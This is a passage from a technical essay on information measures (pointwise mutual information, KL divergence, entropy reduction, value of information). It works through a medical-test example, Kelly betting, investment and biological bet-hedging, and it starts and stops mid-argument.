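The two scores rank the results in opposite orders. The positive result changed the doctor's belief more, but moved it towards 50%, while the negative result mostly confirmed what the doctor already thought.

KITP's *Simple Measures of Visual Encoding vs. Information Theory*, a set of slides on how nerve cells represent what an animal sees, has a smaller example. A cell gives one of two responses, each half the time. One response means the animal saw the first of two pictures, and the other leaves an even chance between them, so the first picture has a prior of 0.75. The clear response lowers entropy by 0.81 bits and the ambiguous one raises it by 0.19 bits, an average reduction of 0.311 bits. The KL divergences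 are 0.415 bits for the clear response and 0.208 bits for the ambiguous one, which also average 0.311 bits.

Neuroscientists commonly used the KL divergence as the information in one response until DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, pointed out a flaw. The KL divergences of successive responses do not add up to the KL divergence of the whole sequence. Suppose the doctor runs test A twice and gets a positive, then a negative. The doctor's belief goes from 0.2 to 0.529, then to 0.123.

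| Score in bits | First result (positive) | Second result (negative) | Sum of the two | Both results scored at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.383 | 0.528 | 0.911 | 0.030 |
| Fall in entropy | -0.276 | 0.459 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

The two KL divergences add up to 0.911 bits, although the two results together have barely changed the belief. In the extreme case that *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* describes, the second response restores the original belief exactly, so the KL divergence is zero for the whole sequence but positive for each step. The falls in entropy over the two steps always add up to the total fall, because the entropy after the first step cancels.

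DeWeese and Meister proved that the fall in entropy is the only measure with this additivity. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) also relies on this result and notes that the measure can be negative. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) reports a matching theorem from DeWeese and Meister's 1999 paper, that the KL divergence is the only measure that averages to MI and is never negative. No score for a single result can therefore be additive, average to MI and never be negative. Any weighted mixture of the two measures also averages to MI, so that property alone can't determine which one to use. Bezzi concludes that the choice should depend on what the researcher wants to learn.

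Additivity is useful for adding up evidence from many observations, such as a long series of spikes recorded by a neuroscientist, but it has an odd consequence for rare states. Among ill patients, test A is positive 90% of the time, so its average fall in entropy is 0.9 × (-0.276) + 0.1 × 0.526 = -0.195 bits. By this measure, testing ill patients makes the doctor less informed. But the average PMI for ill patients is 0.99 bits, because the test usually moves the doctor towards the truth. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, a study of simulated nerve cells, describes the same pattern for unusual stimuli. Weak evidence raises the entropy at first, even as it makes the belief more correct.

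### The same scores as payoffs

MI equals VoI when a doctor's decision is which probability to report and the doctor's utility is the log score. For this decision, all three scores in bits can be interpreted in terms of utility.

PMI is the gain in score this doctor actually makes from a test result. If the patient is ill and tests positive, the doctor reports 0.529 instead of 0.2 and scores -0.918 instead of -2.322, a gain of 1.40. If the patient is ill and tests negative, the doctor reports 0.030 and scores -5.044, which is 2.72 lower than without the test.

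The KL divergence and the fall in entropy compare the doctor's expected score with different baselines. After a positive result, the doctor expects a score of -0.998 from the new report. Still reporting 0.2 would now give an expected score of -1.381, and the difference of 0.383 is the KL divergence. Before the test, the doctor expected -0.722 from reporting 0.2, and the change from that to -0.998, which is -0.276, is the fall in entropy. So the KL divergence measures the gain from updating the report, given what the doctor now knows. The fall in entropy measures the whole change in expected score since before the test, including the change that would have occurred if the doctor had kept reporting 0.2.

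The same distinction applies to treatment. Compared with not testing, the doctor gains 75 on ill patients who test positive and loses 25 on well patients who do. Patients who test negative contribute 0, because the doctor would not have treated them anyway. The 2% who are ill and test negative are the worst cases in bits, but the doctor does no worse on them than without the test.

After a positive result, the doctor's expected gain from treating is 0.529 × 75 - 0.471 × 25 = 27.9. This is the result's ex post value, which is the expected utility of the new best action minus that of the old one, both under the posterior. The negative result has an ex post value of 0. Weighted by the probability of each result, the two values average to the VoI of 9.5. The ranking by ex post value is the reverse of the ranking by entropy reduction, since the positive result raises the doctor's uncertainty and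 the negative result removes 73% of it.

### Why a discouraging result has value

In this example, the ex post value of each result equals the change in the doctor's expected utility, because the old action was not to treat, which has a utility of 0 whatever the belief. The two differ when the old action was to treat. Suppose the treatment is milder, so that treating an ill patient has a utility of 90, treating a well one -10, and not treating 0. The threshold is now 0.1. With a prior of 0.2, the doctor treats at once, with an expected utility of 0.2 × 90 - 0.8 × 10 = 10.

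After a negative result on test A, the probability of illness is 0.030. Treating would now have an expected utility of 0.030 × 90 - 0.970 × 10 = -6.97, so the doctor doesn't treat and expects 0. The result's ex post value is therefore 6.97, the difference between not treating and treating. The doctor's expected utility has fallen from 10 to 0, but the result did no harm, because it didn't change the patient's health.

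| | Positive result | Negative result | Average over results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.25: change in expected utility | 27.9 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Threshold 0.25: ex post value | 27.9 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Threshold 0.1: change in expected utility | 32.9 | -10 | 4.6 |
| Threshold 0.1: ex post value | 0 | 6.97 | 4.6 |

DeGroot makes this argument in general form. He first defines the information in an observation as the change in expected utility, which can be negative. When it is, he argues, the decision-maker should not regret the observation, throw it away, or conclude that it contained negative information. An observation that spreads the posterior out is as informative as one that narrows it, because it shows that the prior was probably concentrated in the wrong place. He therefore redefines the information as the ex post value, which cannot be negative, since the new best action is at least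 as good as the old one under the new belief. Both definitions have the same average.

The ex post value can be read from a plot of V, the highest expected utility available at each belief. It is the height of V at the posterior above the straight line for the action that was best at the prior. With a threshold of 0.1, the line for treating runs from -10 at P(ill) = 0 to 90 at P(ill) = 1. At P(ill) = 0.030 the line is at -6.97 and V is 0, so the ex post value is 6.97. If the decision is to name the state, with 1 point for being right, a positive result on test A lowers the doctor's chance of being right from 0.80 to 0.529. Its ex post value is still positive, 0.529 - 0.471 = 0.059, because the doctor switches from "well" to "ill".

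DeGroot also argued that the spread of the ex post value matters as well as the mean. If a result is worth much more or much less than expected, the decision-maker may need to check the model behind it. The spread also shows that a test can be better overall without giving a better result every time. In DeGroot's example, a reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3 in one state and between 1 and 4 in the other. A reading between 1 and 3 is useless because both states produce it equally often, and this happens two times in three. Any other reading reveals the state. A cruder report, which gives only whether the reading is above 2, always changes the belief a little. If the states start out equally likely, the full reading gives 1 bit a third of the time and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.333 bits, while the cruder report gives 0.082 bits every time. The full reading is worth at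 least as much on average in every decision, even though the cruder report gives more information two times in three.

### Revaluing earlier results

When results arrive one after another, a later result may change the value a decision-maker assigns to an earlier one. DeGroot calls this revised value retrospective information. It is the expected utility of the action chosen after the earlier result minus that of the action chosen before it, both calculated from the decision-maker's current beliefs.

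Suppose a patient tests positive and then negative, with the original threshold of 0.25. After the first result the doctor decides to treat, and the result is worth 27.9. After the second, the probability of illness is 0.123, and treating has an expected utility of 0.123 × 75 - 0.877 × 25 = -12.7. Looking back, the doctor values the first result at -12.7, because it led to a plan that now looks bad, and the second at +12.7, because it led the doctor to cancel that plan. These values add up to 0, as they should, since the doctor ends up not treating, as before the tests. But the values the doctor assigned as each result came in add up to 27.9 + 12.7 = 40.6.

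The retrospective values of successive results always add up to the value of the whole sequence, even though the KL divergences of the separate results may not add up to that of the sequence. Under the log score, the first result has a retrospective value of -0.498 bits and the second has 0.528 bits, for a total of 0.030 bits, the KL divergence of the whole sequence. Unlike a KL divergence, the retrospective value of an earlier result can be negative.

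DeGroot proved that the expected change from such a revision is zero. After the first positive, a second run of test A has a 57% chance of another positive, which would raise the probability of illness to 0.835 and the value of the first result to 58.5. There is a 43% chance of a negative, which would lower that value to -12.7. The average is 0.571 × 58.5 - 0.429 × 12.7 = 27.9, which is the doctor's current valuation. If the doctor expected to revise the figure upwards on average, the current figure would be too low.

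### Three conditions for a measure of news

A measure here is a number that depends only on the beliefs before and after the news. DeGroot derives such a measure from a decision. Frankel and Kamenica show that one can also start from three conditions on the measure itself.

- Null-information: news that leaves the belief unchanged scores zero.
- Positivity: no news has a negative score.
- Order-invariance: if two pieces of news are on the way, the expected sum of their scores does not depend on which arrives first.

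Their theorem is that a measure meets all three conditions if and only if it is the ex post value of news in some decision. The fall in entropy fails Positivity, as the positive result on test A shows. The KL divergence passes, and the proof also explains where it comes from. Start with any concave measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, and take its fall from the prior to the posterior. Adding a multiple of the change in probability doesn't affect the average, because posteriors average back to the prior. The only multiple that prevents the total from ever being negative is the slope of the uncertainty curve at the prior. For entropy, the slope at 0.2 is log2(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits per unit of probability. So

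positive result: -0.276 + 2 × 0.329 = 0.383

negative result: 0.526 - 2 × 0.170 = 0.187

which are the two KL divergences.

The distance between the old and new probabilities is the most obvious measure of how far news moves a belief, but it fails Order-invariance. Suppose the doctor will run test A and also test B, which detects half of the ill patients and is never positive for a well one. The expected total movement of the belief is 0.328 if A's result comes first, 0.284 if B's comes first, and 0.240 if both arrive together. The expected sum of the KL divergences is 0.412 bits in all three cases.

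Every metric has the same problem. A metric behaves like distance on a map, where a journey with a stop on the way is never shorter than the direct one. News sometimes moves a belief back the way it came, and a metric includes the full length of such detours, so the expected total is too high when news arrives in pieces. KL divergence offsets the detours because two steps in the same direction add up to less than one long step. For example, two positive results in a row on test A have KL divergences of 0.383 and 0.300, which add up to 0.683, but the KL divergence of the pair taken at once is 1.346. After a first positive, the sum is too low if the second result is positive and too high if it is negative, and the two errors cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities.

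The conditions require only the *expected* sum to be the same in either order. Frankel and Kamenica note that if the actual sum had to match every time, only a measure that is zero everywhere would also meet the other two conditions. DeWeese and Meister found the same conflict.

The value of news after it arrives matters partly because some sellers of information charge by what the news turns out to be. If utility is in money, the ex post value is the highest price the buyer would not regret having paid. Frankel and Kamenica prove that measures that meet the three conditions are the only payment schemes that never reward an informant for delay. If the doctor paid an informant by how far the belief moved, the informant would earn 0.328 on average by sending A's result and holding back B's, but only 0.240 by sending both at once.

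The conditions value each result by itself, so a result that doesn't change the belief gets a value of zero even if it makes a later test much more useful. An example is an encrypted laboratory report that can't be read until its key arrives.

### Why PMI has to wait for the truth

PMI falls outside Frankel and Kamenica's definition because it depends on the true state as well as on the two beliefs. In DeGroot's terms, it is the retrospective value of a result under the log score, judged by someone who knows the answer. If w(s) is the probability that the judge gives to state s, the value is

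sum over s of w(s) × PMI(s, r)

A positive result on test A is worth -0.332 bits to a judge who still believes the prior, 0.383 bits (the KL divergence) to one who believes the posterior, and 1.40 bits to one who knows that the patient is ill.

The doctor therefore cannot use PMI to make decisions when the result arrives. The best available estimate of PMI is the KL divergence, which is a good estimate only if the posterior is accurate. Once the definitive diagnoses are in, PMI can be used to check the doctor's beliefs. The KL divergence and the fall in entropy cannot, because they are calculated from those beliefs, whether or not they are right. If the doctor's figures for test A are right, PMI will average 0.383 bits among patients who test positive. If only 35% of these patients turned out to be ill, instead of the expected 53%, the average would be about zero, and the doctor would have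 scored just as well by ignoring positive results. Because PMI depends on the true answer, training a machine with PMI as its reward also requires cases where the answer is known, or some estimate of the answer.

### When a reward has to equal PMI

PMI is a reward here because the doctor agreed to the log score as the payoff. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) starts instead from an agent whose behaviour matches Bayes' rule and asks what its rewards must have been.

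The agents in question start with default probabilities for their options. When a signal arrives, they choose new probabilities that balance reward against a penalty for departing from the default, and the penalty is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. Models of this type are common in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward. The best new probabilities have a known form. With the penalty measured in bits at a price of 1 per bit, and no future rewards to consider,

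new probability of x = default probability of x × 2^reward(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all options, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The agent's best achievable total, reward minus penalty, is log2(Z).

Suppose now that the new probabilities are exactly a Bayesian posterior, so that the signal is a real observation and one joint distribution covers both signals and options. Taking logarithms gives

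reward(x) - log2(Z) = log2 [ P(x given signal) / P(x) ]

and the right-hand side is the PMI between the option and the signal. Ortega's general version also includes a price for each unit of KL divergence, a context that the agent already knows, and the value of whatever happens later, which is added to the reward.

In the doctor example, the options are to say "ill" or "well", with default probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the signal is a positive result on test A. A reward of 2.17 for "ill" and 0 for "well" multiplies the weight of "ill" by 4.5, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.8. Dividing by their sum, Z = 1.7, gives new probabilities of 0.529 and 0.471, the same as the posterior. Subtracting log2(Z) = 0.77 from the two rewards gives 1.40 and -0.77, the PMI values in the first table.

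Rewards of 12.17 and 10 would produce the same behaviour, because adding the same bonus to every option raises log2(Z) by the amount of the bonus. An observer who sees only the agent's probabilities can therefore work out the differences between rewards in a given situation, but not their absolute level. In Ortega's terms, the reward equals PMI only up to a baseline.

The condition also restricts which rewards are possible. Posteriors have to average back to the prior, so an agent whose rewards favour "ill" after both a positive and a negative result cannot be following Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.2. If the value of a situation may depend only on what the agent knows, not on the order in which it learned it, the rewards for updating on the signal also constrain the rewards for updating on the option. Ortega stresses that exact agreement with Bayes' rule is a strong assumption that most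 agents with a KL penalty do not meet. Their new probabilities have the same form as a posterior but need not come from a single joint distribution, and when they don't, their rewards may differ from PMI.

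## When is mutual information the growth that a gambler, an investor or a population gains?

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who faces the same logarithmic payoff as the doctor who reports a probability, but because of reinvestment rather than a registry's choice of scoring rule. The gambler reinvests everything, so each bet multiplies the money by some factor, and the logarithm of the total growth is the sum of the logarithms of these factors. For this gambler, the mutual information of a tip is the number of extra doublings it brings per bet, on average.

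### A gambler with a private wire

Suppose the same two horses race every week. The outsider wins with probability 0.2 and the favourite with probability 0.8, independently each time. Before each race, a private wire gives the gambler a tip as accurate as test A. The tip is for the outsider before 90% of the races the outsider wins and 20% of the races it loses. A tip for the outsider raises the outsider's probability of winning to 0.529, and a tip for the favourite lowers that probability to 0.030.

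Let o₁ and o₂ be the dollars the bookmaker returns for each winning dollar on the outsider and the favourite. A gambler who believes the outsider wins with probability p stakes a fraction b of all capital on it and the rest on the favourite. Capital is multiplied by b × o₁ if the outsider wins and by (1 - b) × o₂ if it loses. By the law of large numbers, the average number of doublings per race settles at

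G = p log2(b o₁) + (1 - p) log2((1 - b) o₂)

= [p log2(o₁) + (1 - p) log2(o₂)] + [p log2(b) + (1 - p) log2(1 - b)]

The second bracket is the expected log score of a doctor who believes p and reports b, so it is highest at b = p, where it equals minus the entropy of the belief. The best stakes therefore match the gambler's probabilities, whatever odds the bookmaker posts. The first bracket contains the odds, and the tip does not change its average because posteriors average back to the prior. It cancels when one subtracts the growth rate without the tip from the growth rate with it, leaving

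gain in G = entropy of the prior - expected entropy of the posterior = MI

This tip adds 0.2535 doublings per race to the growth of the gambler's capital. At fair odds, which return 5 dollars per dollar bet on the outsider and 1.25 on the favourite, the capital does not grow without the tip. If both horses return 2 dollars, the tip raises growth from 0.278 to 0.532 doublings per race, which is the same gain. At fair odds, each race multiplies the capital by the winner's probability after the tip divided by its probability before, and the logarithm of this factor is the PMI. The factor is 2.65 when the outsider wins after a tip for it, and 0.15 when the outsider wins after a tip for the favourite. A typical run of 100 races at fair odds multiplies the capital by about 40 million.

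At fair odds, a gambler who bets everything on the horse with the best expected return, given the tip, multiplies expected capital by 1.7 per race, compared with 1.35 for proportional stakes. But the chosen horse loses in 18% of races, and a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, so fewer than 2% of such gamblers still have any money after 20 races.

Kelly proved that proportional stakes eventually overtake any other fixed rule with probability one, but left open whether a rule that changes with time or past results could do better. Breiman showed in 1961 that no such rule does better in the long run when periods are independent and have the same distribution. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) proves that, for any market process, no strategy does better in the long run than maximising the expected logarithm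 of wealth at each step.

### Ordinary markets and the upper bound

The derivation assumes that the gambler stakes all their capital, which does no harm when the bookmaker takes no cut. Spreading money over the horses in inverse proportion to the odds then returns the amount staked whichever horse wins, so it is equivalent to holding cash. If the track takes a cut, the spread bet returns less than the stake and the identity fails. With a 20% cut, the fair odds of 5 and 1.25 drop to 4 and 1. The gambler then bets only after a tip for the outsider, staking 37% of capital, and the tips add 0.087 doublings of capital per race instead of 0.2535.

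Barron and Cover (1988), in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, proved that the gain cannot go the other way. In any market where an investor divides capital among assets and reinvests, each bit of side information at most doubles the resulting wealth. Their proof compares an investor who knows the posterior with one who still uses the prior. Let R be the first investor's wealth after one period divided by the second's. Then

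expected log2(R) under the posterior ≤ log2(expected R under the prior) + KL divergence

The inequality follows from the concavity of the logarithm. The first term on the right is at most zero because the second investor holds the best portfolio for the prior. If the expected ratio of another portfolio's return to this one's were above 1, moving a little money into the other portfolio would raise the expected logarithm of the return. The gain from one result is therefore at most its KL divergence, so the average gain over results is at most the MI. In the race with a 20% cut, a tip for the outsider brings a gain of 0.257 doublings, less than its KL divergence of 0.383.

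Barron and Cover also show how loose the bound can be. In their example, one stock always returns the money invested, while another falls to either a half or three quarters of its price, with equal chances. A forecast of the second stock's price contains one bit, but the first stock is the better choice either way, so the forecast adds nothing to growth. Erkip and Cover (1998) note in *The Efficiency of Investment Information* that, for markets in general, no closed formula exists for the best portfolio or its growth rate.

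### Tips that arrive over time

The result of a race may also depend on earlier results, so a gambler can learn from those as well as from tips. Rivoire and Leibler (2010) work out this case in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*. Suppose two horses are equally good over the year, but last week's winner wins again 90% of the time. Remembering the last result adds 0.531 doublings per race. A tip that is right 90% of the time would add the same amount for a gambler with no memory. For a gambler who remembers the last result, the tip adds only 0.211, because it partly repeats what that result showed.

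The mutual information between the whole series of results and the whole series of tips is larger than 0.211 bits per race. Next week's tip contains information about next week's winner, who is probably also this week's winner, but it arrives too late for this week's bet. Directed information leaves such contributions out:

directed information = sum over t of MI(result t; tips 1 to t, given results 1 to t - 1)

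If the bookmaker takes no cut and only bets on the winner pay out, tips raise a gambler's best growth rate by the directed information per race. Directed information is the sum, over races t, of the mutual information between tips 1 to t and the winner of race t, given the earlier winners. Replacing "tips 1 to t" with all the tips, including future ones, turns this sum into ordinary mutual information.

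Suppose the races are independent coin flips and each tip names last week's winner. The mutual information between the tips and the winners is almost one bit per race, but the directed information from the tips to the winners is zero because the gambler already knows last week's winner.

### What investors who fear ruin would pay

Kelly's gambler cares about the long run. In *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2011) study whether entropy also matters for a single investment. They ask what people would pay for a test before investing, and they restrict both the people and the investments they consider.

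The investors never become more willing to risk a given share of their wealth as they grow richer, and they regard ruin as infinitely bad. Given the first condition, the second is equivalent to a relative risk aversion of at least 1 at every level of wealth. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly a person dislikes gambles over a share of their wealth, and it is exactly 1 for logarithmic utility. The "no-arbitrage" investments have an expected payoff of zero or less under the prior, so no investor in the class would take them without further information. Investors can always decline an investment.

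Test X then ranks above test Y if, at every wealth and price where all investors would refuse X whatever investments are on offer, they would all refuse Y too. In effect, the ranking compares the highest price that anyone in the class would pay for each test.

That highest price comes from the logarithmic investor, who is the least risk-averse member of the class. Cabrales and colleagues prove that if this investor refuses a test when offered every no-arbitrage investment, everyone else refuses it too. The rest is Kelly's calculation. After a result, the logarithmic investor arranges to hold wealth × posterior / prior in each state, which raises expected log wealth by the KL divergence, or by MI on average over results. The test is worth buying as long as

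price ≤ wealth × (1 - 2^(-MI))

The limit is 16% of wealth for test A and 39% for a test that reveals the state. Since the limit rises with MI, the fall in entropy can be used to rank any two tests for a given prior. This ranking agrees with Blackwell's criterion, under which a test beats any noisier copy of itself, and it also covers the many pairs that Blackwell's criterion leaves unranked.

Cabrales and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy is the one objective measure of how informative a test is. Their definition supports a weaker claim, because the test for which some investor in the class would pay the highest price need not be the better test for every investor. In one of their examples, three states are equally likely. Test 1 shows whether the third state is true and has an MI of 0.918 bits. Test 2 gives a particular signal always in state 1, a tenth of the time in state 2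 and never in state 3, and has an MI of 0.792 bits. They describe test 1 as more valuable for every investor and every investment problem they consider, which their definition does not establish.

But the entropy ranking applies when every fair bet is available, and it need not hold for an investor with fewer choices. If a logarithmic investor can only make a fair bet on state 1, test 1 raises expected log wealth by 0.057 bits and test 2 raises it by 0.387 bits. This investor would therefore pay up to 4% of wealth for test 1 and up to 23% for test 2.

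The ranking also depends on the prior. Cabrales and colleagues prove that no numerical index can represent their ordering for all priors at once. For example, test B detects half of the ill patients and is never positive for a well one, while its mirror image detects every ill patient but is also positive for half of the well ones. At a prior of 0.2, B has an MI of 0.269 bits and its mirror image 0.171. At a prior of 0.8 the figures swap. An index that did not depend on the prior would have to rank the same test first at every prior, or tie them.

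### Seeds, bacteria and cues

Populations reinvest too, since offspring have offspring. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces biological bet-hedging to the puzzle of why some seeds of desert annuals stay dormant even in good years. A plant whose seeds all germinate in the same year loses them all if there is a drought.

*The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2005) and a longer paper with the same title (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) adapt Kelly's race to model evolution. Each year the environment takes one of several states, the same for the whole population. Each organism develops into one type, and only the type that matches the year survives to reproduce. Natural selection favours the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate, and that lineage produces each type in proportion to the probability of its matching year. If all the organisms receive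 the same cue before developing, the best lineage matches its proportions to the posterior probabilities, and its growth rate rises by the MI between cue and environment. In one example from the 2010 paper, the two types have 7 and 3.5 offspring in their matching years, and these numbers cancel out of the value of the cue, as the odds did.

*Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* applies the same calculation to seeds that either germinate or stay dormant. Without a cue, growth falls short of the maximum by the entropy of the environment. A cue reduces this shortfall by its MI with the environment.

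The identity changes when the wrong type can survive. Bergstrom and Lachmann plot a case in which the right type always has a fitness of 1, while the wrong type has a fitness of 0.65 in environment 1 and 0.35 in environment 2. A lineage does best by mixing types only when the probability of environment 1 is between 0.547 and 0.841. Outside that range, it does best by producing a single type.

| Probability of environment 1 | Cue | MI in bits | Doublings gained per generation |
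|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Weak: moves it to 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.7 | Perfect | 0.881 | 0.364 |
| 0.2 | As accurate as test A | 0.2535 | 0 |

The weak cue is worth exactly its MI because the lineage mixes types both before and after seeing it. With the perfect cue, the lineage stops mixing types, and the cue is worth less than its MI because producing the wrong type was never fatal. The third cue raises the probability of environment 1 to 0.529 at most, so the lineage produces type 2 whatever the cue shows.

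Bergstrom and Lachmann prove that the gain can never exceed the MI as long as everyone gets the same cue. For a perfect cue, this is because a lineage without the cue can have each member guess it at random, using the true frequencies. If the cue would have been c, a fraction P(c) of the members guess right, so the lineage grows at least P(c) times as fast as an informed one. Its average loss in log growth is therefore at most the entropy of the cue, which here equals the MI.

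Rivoire and Leibler show that the gain can exceed the MI limit when each organism senses the environment for itself. Suppose all organisms share one environment, mismatches are fatal, and each organism receives its own signal with the accuracy of test A. If each follows its signal, 90% of the population survives in the rare years and 80% in the common ones. The gain is 0.434 doublings per generation, although each signal has an MI of 0.2535 bits. This is possible because independent errors kill a minority of the population each year, whereas a wrong shared signal misleads the whole population at once.

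Individuals may also face different environments. Bergstrom and Lachmann limit their model to shared risks such as drought, which hits everybody, and leave out risks such as predation, which mostly strikes one animal at a time. When each organism faces its own environment, a large population's growth depends on the arithmetic mean of survival. Without a cue, all adopt the common type and 80% survive. With a cue like test A, 82% survive.

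| Environment | Cue | Doublings gained per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 0.2535 |
| Shared | Sensed separately | 0.434 |
| Separate for each organism | Sensed separately | 0.036 |

The cue is equally accurate in all three rows. In the last row, the decision is to name the state, with one point for being right, on a logarithmic scale.

Newer work looks for relations that hold without the strict assumptions. *The Physics of Life*, a 2025 review, points to rate-distortion theory, which assigns a loss to each pairing of environment and cue and so accounts for payoffs. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, simulate populations whose members switch between two types while the environment switches between two states. Their MI is between environment and type, so it measures how well the population fits its environment, not how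 good its cue is. They rescale fitness to be 0 when types are unrelated to the environment and 1 when the fit is perfect. In their symmetric model, a population that fits 90% of the time has a rescaled fitness of 0.8 and an MI of 0.531 bits, and fitness and MI always rise together.

Chatterjee and colleagues propose treating information and fitness as equivalent on this basis, but they also show that the two rise together only if the overall frequencies of the environments and types stay fixed. In a model of bacteria that can go dormant to survive an antibiotic, the MI kept rising as the killing rate increased, while rescaled fitness rose and then fell, and the actual growth rate fell throughout.

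### A bettor who cannot reinvest

Kelly's paper gives a simple case in which mutual information is not what the gambler gains. The gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His gains then add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on the horse with the highest expected return. At fair odds, a tip as accurate as test A raises that return from $1 to $1.70.

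Which tip is better can depend on whether the gambler reinvests, even when the races and odds are the same. A tip as accurate as test B picks out the outsider before half of the races the outsider wins and never before a race it loses. This raises the expected return on the weekly dollar to only 1.50, so the bettor with an allowance prefers the tip like A. The gambler who reinvests prefers the tip like B, because it gives 0.269 doublings per race, against 0.2535 for the tip like A.

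The link also depends on the investor's attitude to risk. MI sets a ceiling on the price only for investors at least as cautious as the logarithmic one. More cautious investors pay less than the 16% limit, but a risk-neutral investor who can place any fair bet would pay up to 41% of their wealth for test A, which is more than the logarithmic investor would pay for a perfect test.

The doctor's treatment decision has none of the features that produced the logarithm. Treating one patient well does not multiply the stakes for the next, so 100 patients who take test A gain 100 × 9.5 = 950 in expectation. The patients do not all fall ill together, and the expected total would be the same if they did. The worst outcome is a loss of 25, which ruins nobody. Because 75 and -25 are already utilities, the doctor maximises their plain average, as the bettor with the weekly dollar does.

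## How far can the two scores disagree about which test is best?

Suppose the doctor can order either test A or test B at the same cost. Test B detects half of the ill patients and is never positive for a well one, so a positive result makes illness certain and a negative one lowers its probability from 0.2 to 0.111. The MI is 0.269 bits for B and 0.2535 for A, so a doctor who chooses by MI orders B. But B leads to treatment for only 10% of patients, all of them ill, and its VoI is 0.1 × 75 = 7.5, against 9.5 for A.

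With a harsher treatment, the doctor would be right to choose B. If treating an ill patient is worth +50 and treating a well one -50, the threshold is 0.5, and a positive result on A, which raises the probability of illness to 0.529, barely justifies treatment. The MI of both tests stays the same, but the VoI of A falls to 0.18 × 50 - 0.16 × 50 = 1, while the VoI of B is 0.1 × 50 = 5.

The table adds test C, which is positive for every ill patient and for 76% of the well ones. It also adds the milder treatment from earlier, which is worth +90 for the ill and -10 for the well.

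| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI in bits | 0.2535 | 0.269 | 0.070 |
| VoI at threshold 0.1 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.92 |
| VoI at threshold 0.25 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| VoI at threshold 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the test with the most bits has no value, and the test with the fewest has some.

A is worth more than B at every threshold from 0.030 to 1/3, and B is worth more at every threshold above that. In the weighted sum over thresholds that makes up MI, A leads by 0.103 bits below 1/3, and B leads by 0.119 bits above it. Of B's 0.119 bits, 0.092 come from thresholds above 0.529, where A is worth nothing. B therefore has the higher MI because the sum includes high thresholds, which apply to treatments much more dangerous than this one.

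### Where the disagreement comes from

With test A, 2% of all patients are ill but test negative, and 16% are treated unnecessarily. With test B, 10% are ill but test negative, and none are treated unnecessarily. At the original stakes, the loss from missing an ill patient is three times the loss from an unnecessary treatment, so the expected loss is 5.5 for A and 7.5 for B. With the harsher treatment, the loss from either mistake is 50, so the expected loss is 9 for A and 5 for B. MI depends on how probable the mistakes are but not on how large the losses are.

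Test C has no value at the original threshold for another reason. A positive result raises the probability of illness from 0.2 to 0.2475, just short of the 0.25 threshold. A negative result rules out the illness, but the doctor was not going to treat that patient anyway. Neither result changes the doctor's action, although two positive results in a row would justify treatment. Another test detects only one ill patient in 20 but is never positive for a well one. It provides 0.024 bits, fewer than C's 0.070, but it is worth 0.75, because the doctor treats the 1% of patients who test positive and gains 75 on each.

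MI also counts information about parts of the hidden variable that are irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the hidden variable includes which variant of a harmless gene the patient carries, and the two variants are equally common. A test that reveals the variant has an MI of one bit, more than the 0.722 bits of a perfect test for the illness. But it does not help the doctor decide whether to treat.

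### Measuring information about the best action

One possible remedy is to measure the MI between the test result and the best action, instead of between the result and the whole hidden variable. Tuisov distinguishes the full environment from a "decision-relevant target", such as the identity of the best option, and measures only information about the target. The gene test has an MI of zero under this measure.

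The remedy also helps when a test provides both useful and irrelevant information. In the earlier example with two strains, only patients with the severe strain, 10% of the total, benefit from treatment. Test A provides 0.2535 bits about the patient's condition but only 0.111 bits about the best action. The other 0.143 bits help to distinguish mild cases from well patients, and neither group should be treated.

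The remedy doesn't change the MI of tests A, B and C in the original problem. Treating is best exactly when the patient is ill, so information about the best action is the same as information about the illness. B still has a higher MI than A, and C still has 0.070 bits.

The new target can also leave out information that matters. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely conditions and the doctor must give drug X or drug Y. Giving the wrong drug is worth 0.

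| Condition | Best drug | Utility of the best drug | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 100 | red |
| 2 | X | 1 | blue |
| 3 | Y | 100 | blue |
| 4 | Y | 1 | red |

After a red result, the condition is 1 or 4, so X and Y are still equally likely to be the best drug. The same is true after a blue result, so the MI between the result and the best drug is zero. But a doctor who sees red should give X, because wrongly giving X loses only 1 unit of utility, while wrongly giving Y loses 100. A doctor who sees blue should give Y. Choosing this way raises expected utility from 25.25 to 50, so the test's VoI is 24.75, compared with 25.25 for perfect information. Tuisov notes that knowing which option is best usually does not determine how much utility a wrong choice would lose.

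MI can rank tests badly even when the target contains everything the loss depends on. Tuisov proves this with two independent unknown bits. X is 0 or 1 with equal chances, and W is 1 with a probability q below one half. The decision is to name both bits. Naming W wrongly adds a loss of 1/(1 + ε) and naming X wrongly adds ε/(1 + ε), where ε is small, so the total never exceeds 1. Two tests of equal cost are available, one revealing X and the other revealing W. The best action is to name the correct pair, so information about the best action is the same as information about the state.

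The test for X has an MI of 1 bit, and the test for W has the entropy of a bit with probability q, which is less than 1. Choosing by MI therefore means testing X. Without a test, the decision-maker names X wrongly half the time and W wrongly with probability q, so

VoI of testing X = ε / (2(1 + ε))

VoI of testing W = q / (1 + ε)

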